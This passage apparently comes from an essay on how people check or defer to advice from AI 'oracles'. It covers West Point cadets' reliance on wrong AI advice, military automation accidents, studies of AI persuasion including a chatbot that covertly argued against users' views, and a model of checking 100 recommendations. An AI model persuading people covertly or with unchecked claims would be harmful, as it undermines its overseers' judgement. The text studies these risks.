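Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or under and had attended university. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8 percent of the easier rounds, compared with 18 percent for the public. The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of reliability. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested.

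Military training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the researchers surveyed the two groups three years apart and people who choose a military career may differ in other ways. The cadets were also not yet serving officers, and their mistakes had no consequences.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this probably exaggerates their distrust. The total of 516 cadet rounds is almost exactly the number expected if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice. If so, cadets whose first answer already matched the AI's correct advice would count as rejecting it because they kept their answer.

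Real crews have made both kinds of mistake. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries helped cause three deaths, partly because the system misidentified aircraft and crews relied on its automatic settings by default. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

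Armies now have strong reasons to check AI advice faster and with fewer people. Using an AI system called Maven, twenty people in one American unit matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that previously took hours or days. These figures show how much time AI can save, but they don't measure how often the commanders disagreed with it.

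### How an adviser's explanations persuade

An oracle can also influence a decision through the reasons it gives. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted the ratings by 8.3 points on average. AI shifted them by 4.6 points more, although the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. Coaching based on the AI that had beaten the debaters did not close the gap.

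AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers when participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than those who had been coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at telling when their partner was making things up.

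In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for 3,160 American voters to use in everyday life. For some voters, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had changed support for a specific payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, although a more sensitive measure found a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation changed support by 21 points.

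Both studies found that a sustained conversation about a policy can change people's minds. The covert chatbot rarely had one. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw the subject at all. Even those who did moved far less than people in the open conversation, probably because the mentions were so brief. They had a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Weak models or unusually stubborn voters cannot explain the difference, since the same experiment produced the 21-point effect. (That figure measures the share of people in favour, so it is not directly comparable with Hackenburg's points on a 100-point scale.)

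An oracle's owners would be more like the people in the open conversations, because they would ask about the plan and read long answers. An honest oracle would not be trying to persuade them, but its answers could still do so. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot changed people's minds while about 96 percent of its claims met the researchers' standard of accuracy. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced the effect. Ministers, unlike the volunteers in these experiments, also have staff who can check the claims. The owners could also demand short answers, but 50 words would hardly be enough for them to judge a plan to stop a foreign AI developer.

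The AI could help the owners by persuading a reluctant official to act, but the effect may not last as long as the plan. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An official who agreed to an eighteen-month campaign after one conversation might need persuading again halfway through.

### Checking a hundred recommendations

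Suppose an oracle makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are sound and 10 are harmful. A sceptical user spends half a day checking each one and accepts 45 of the sound ones and 1 of the harmful ones. A discerning user spends two days on each and accepts 81 sound ones and 2 harmful ones. A deferential user spends five minutes on each and accepts all 90 sound ones and 9 harmful ones, refusing only one that is outrageous. These acceptance rates and checking times are illustrative, not measured.

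The last three columns give the net benefit, counting each sound recommendation as a gain of 1 and each harmful one as a loss of 1, 10 or 40.

| User | Sound advice accepted | Harmful advice accepted | Working days spent checking | Net benefit if harm costs 1 | If harm costs 10 | If harm costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 45 | 1 | 50 | 44 | 35 | 5 |
| Discerning | 81 | 2 | 200 | 79 | 61 | 1 |
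| Deferential | 90 | 9 | 1 | 81 | 0 | −270 |

If *H* is the loss from each harmful recommendation, the net benefits are 45 − *H* for the sceptical user, 81 − 2*H* for the discerning user and 90 − 9*H* for the deferential user. The deferential user does best only when *H* is below about 1.3, the discerning user between 1.3 and 36, and the sceptical user between 36 and 45. Above 45, all three would do better to ignore the oracle. One mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed state could easily outweigh the benefit of 45 good recommendations.

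The table does not account for delay. Within a three-month lead, the discerning user could check only 31 recommendations and would accept about 25 sound ones and 0.6 harmful ones, for a net benefit of 19 if each harmful one subtracts 10. The sceptical user would finish all 100 in time, for a net benefit of 35. Careful checking can therefore do worse than crude suspicion when time is short, unless several teams share the work.

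However, the calculations treat every recommendation as useful by itself, which favours the sceptical user. If ten sound recommendations were all essential to one plan, and users judged each one independently, the discerning user would accept all ten 35 percent of the time and the sceptical user about 0.1 percent of the time.

People may also follow a recommendation only in part. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 81 percent of participants changed their pension investments after receiving AI advice, but differences between recommendations produced differences only about 28 to 40 percent as large in their final choices. A partial change is often reasonable with a pension, but a government that blocked only a third of a rival's chip shipments might provoke retaliation without slowing the rival much.
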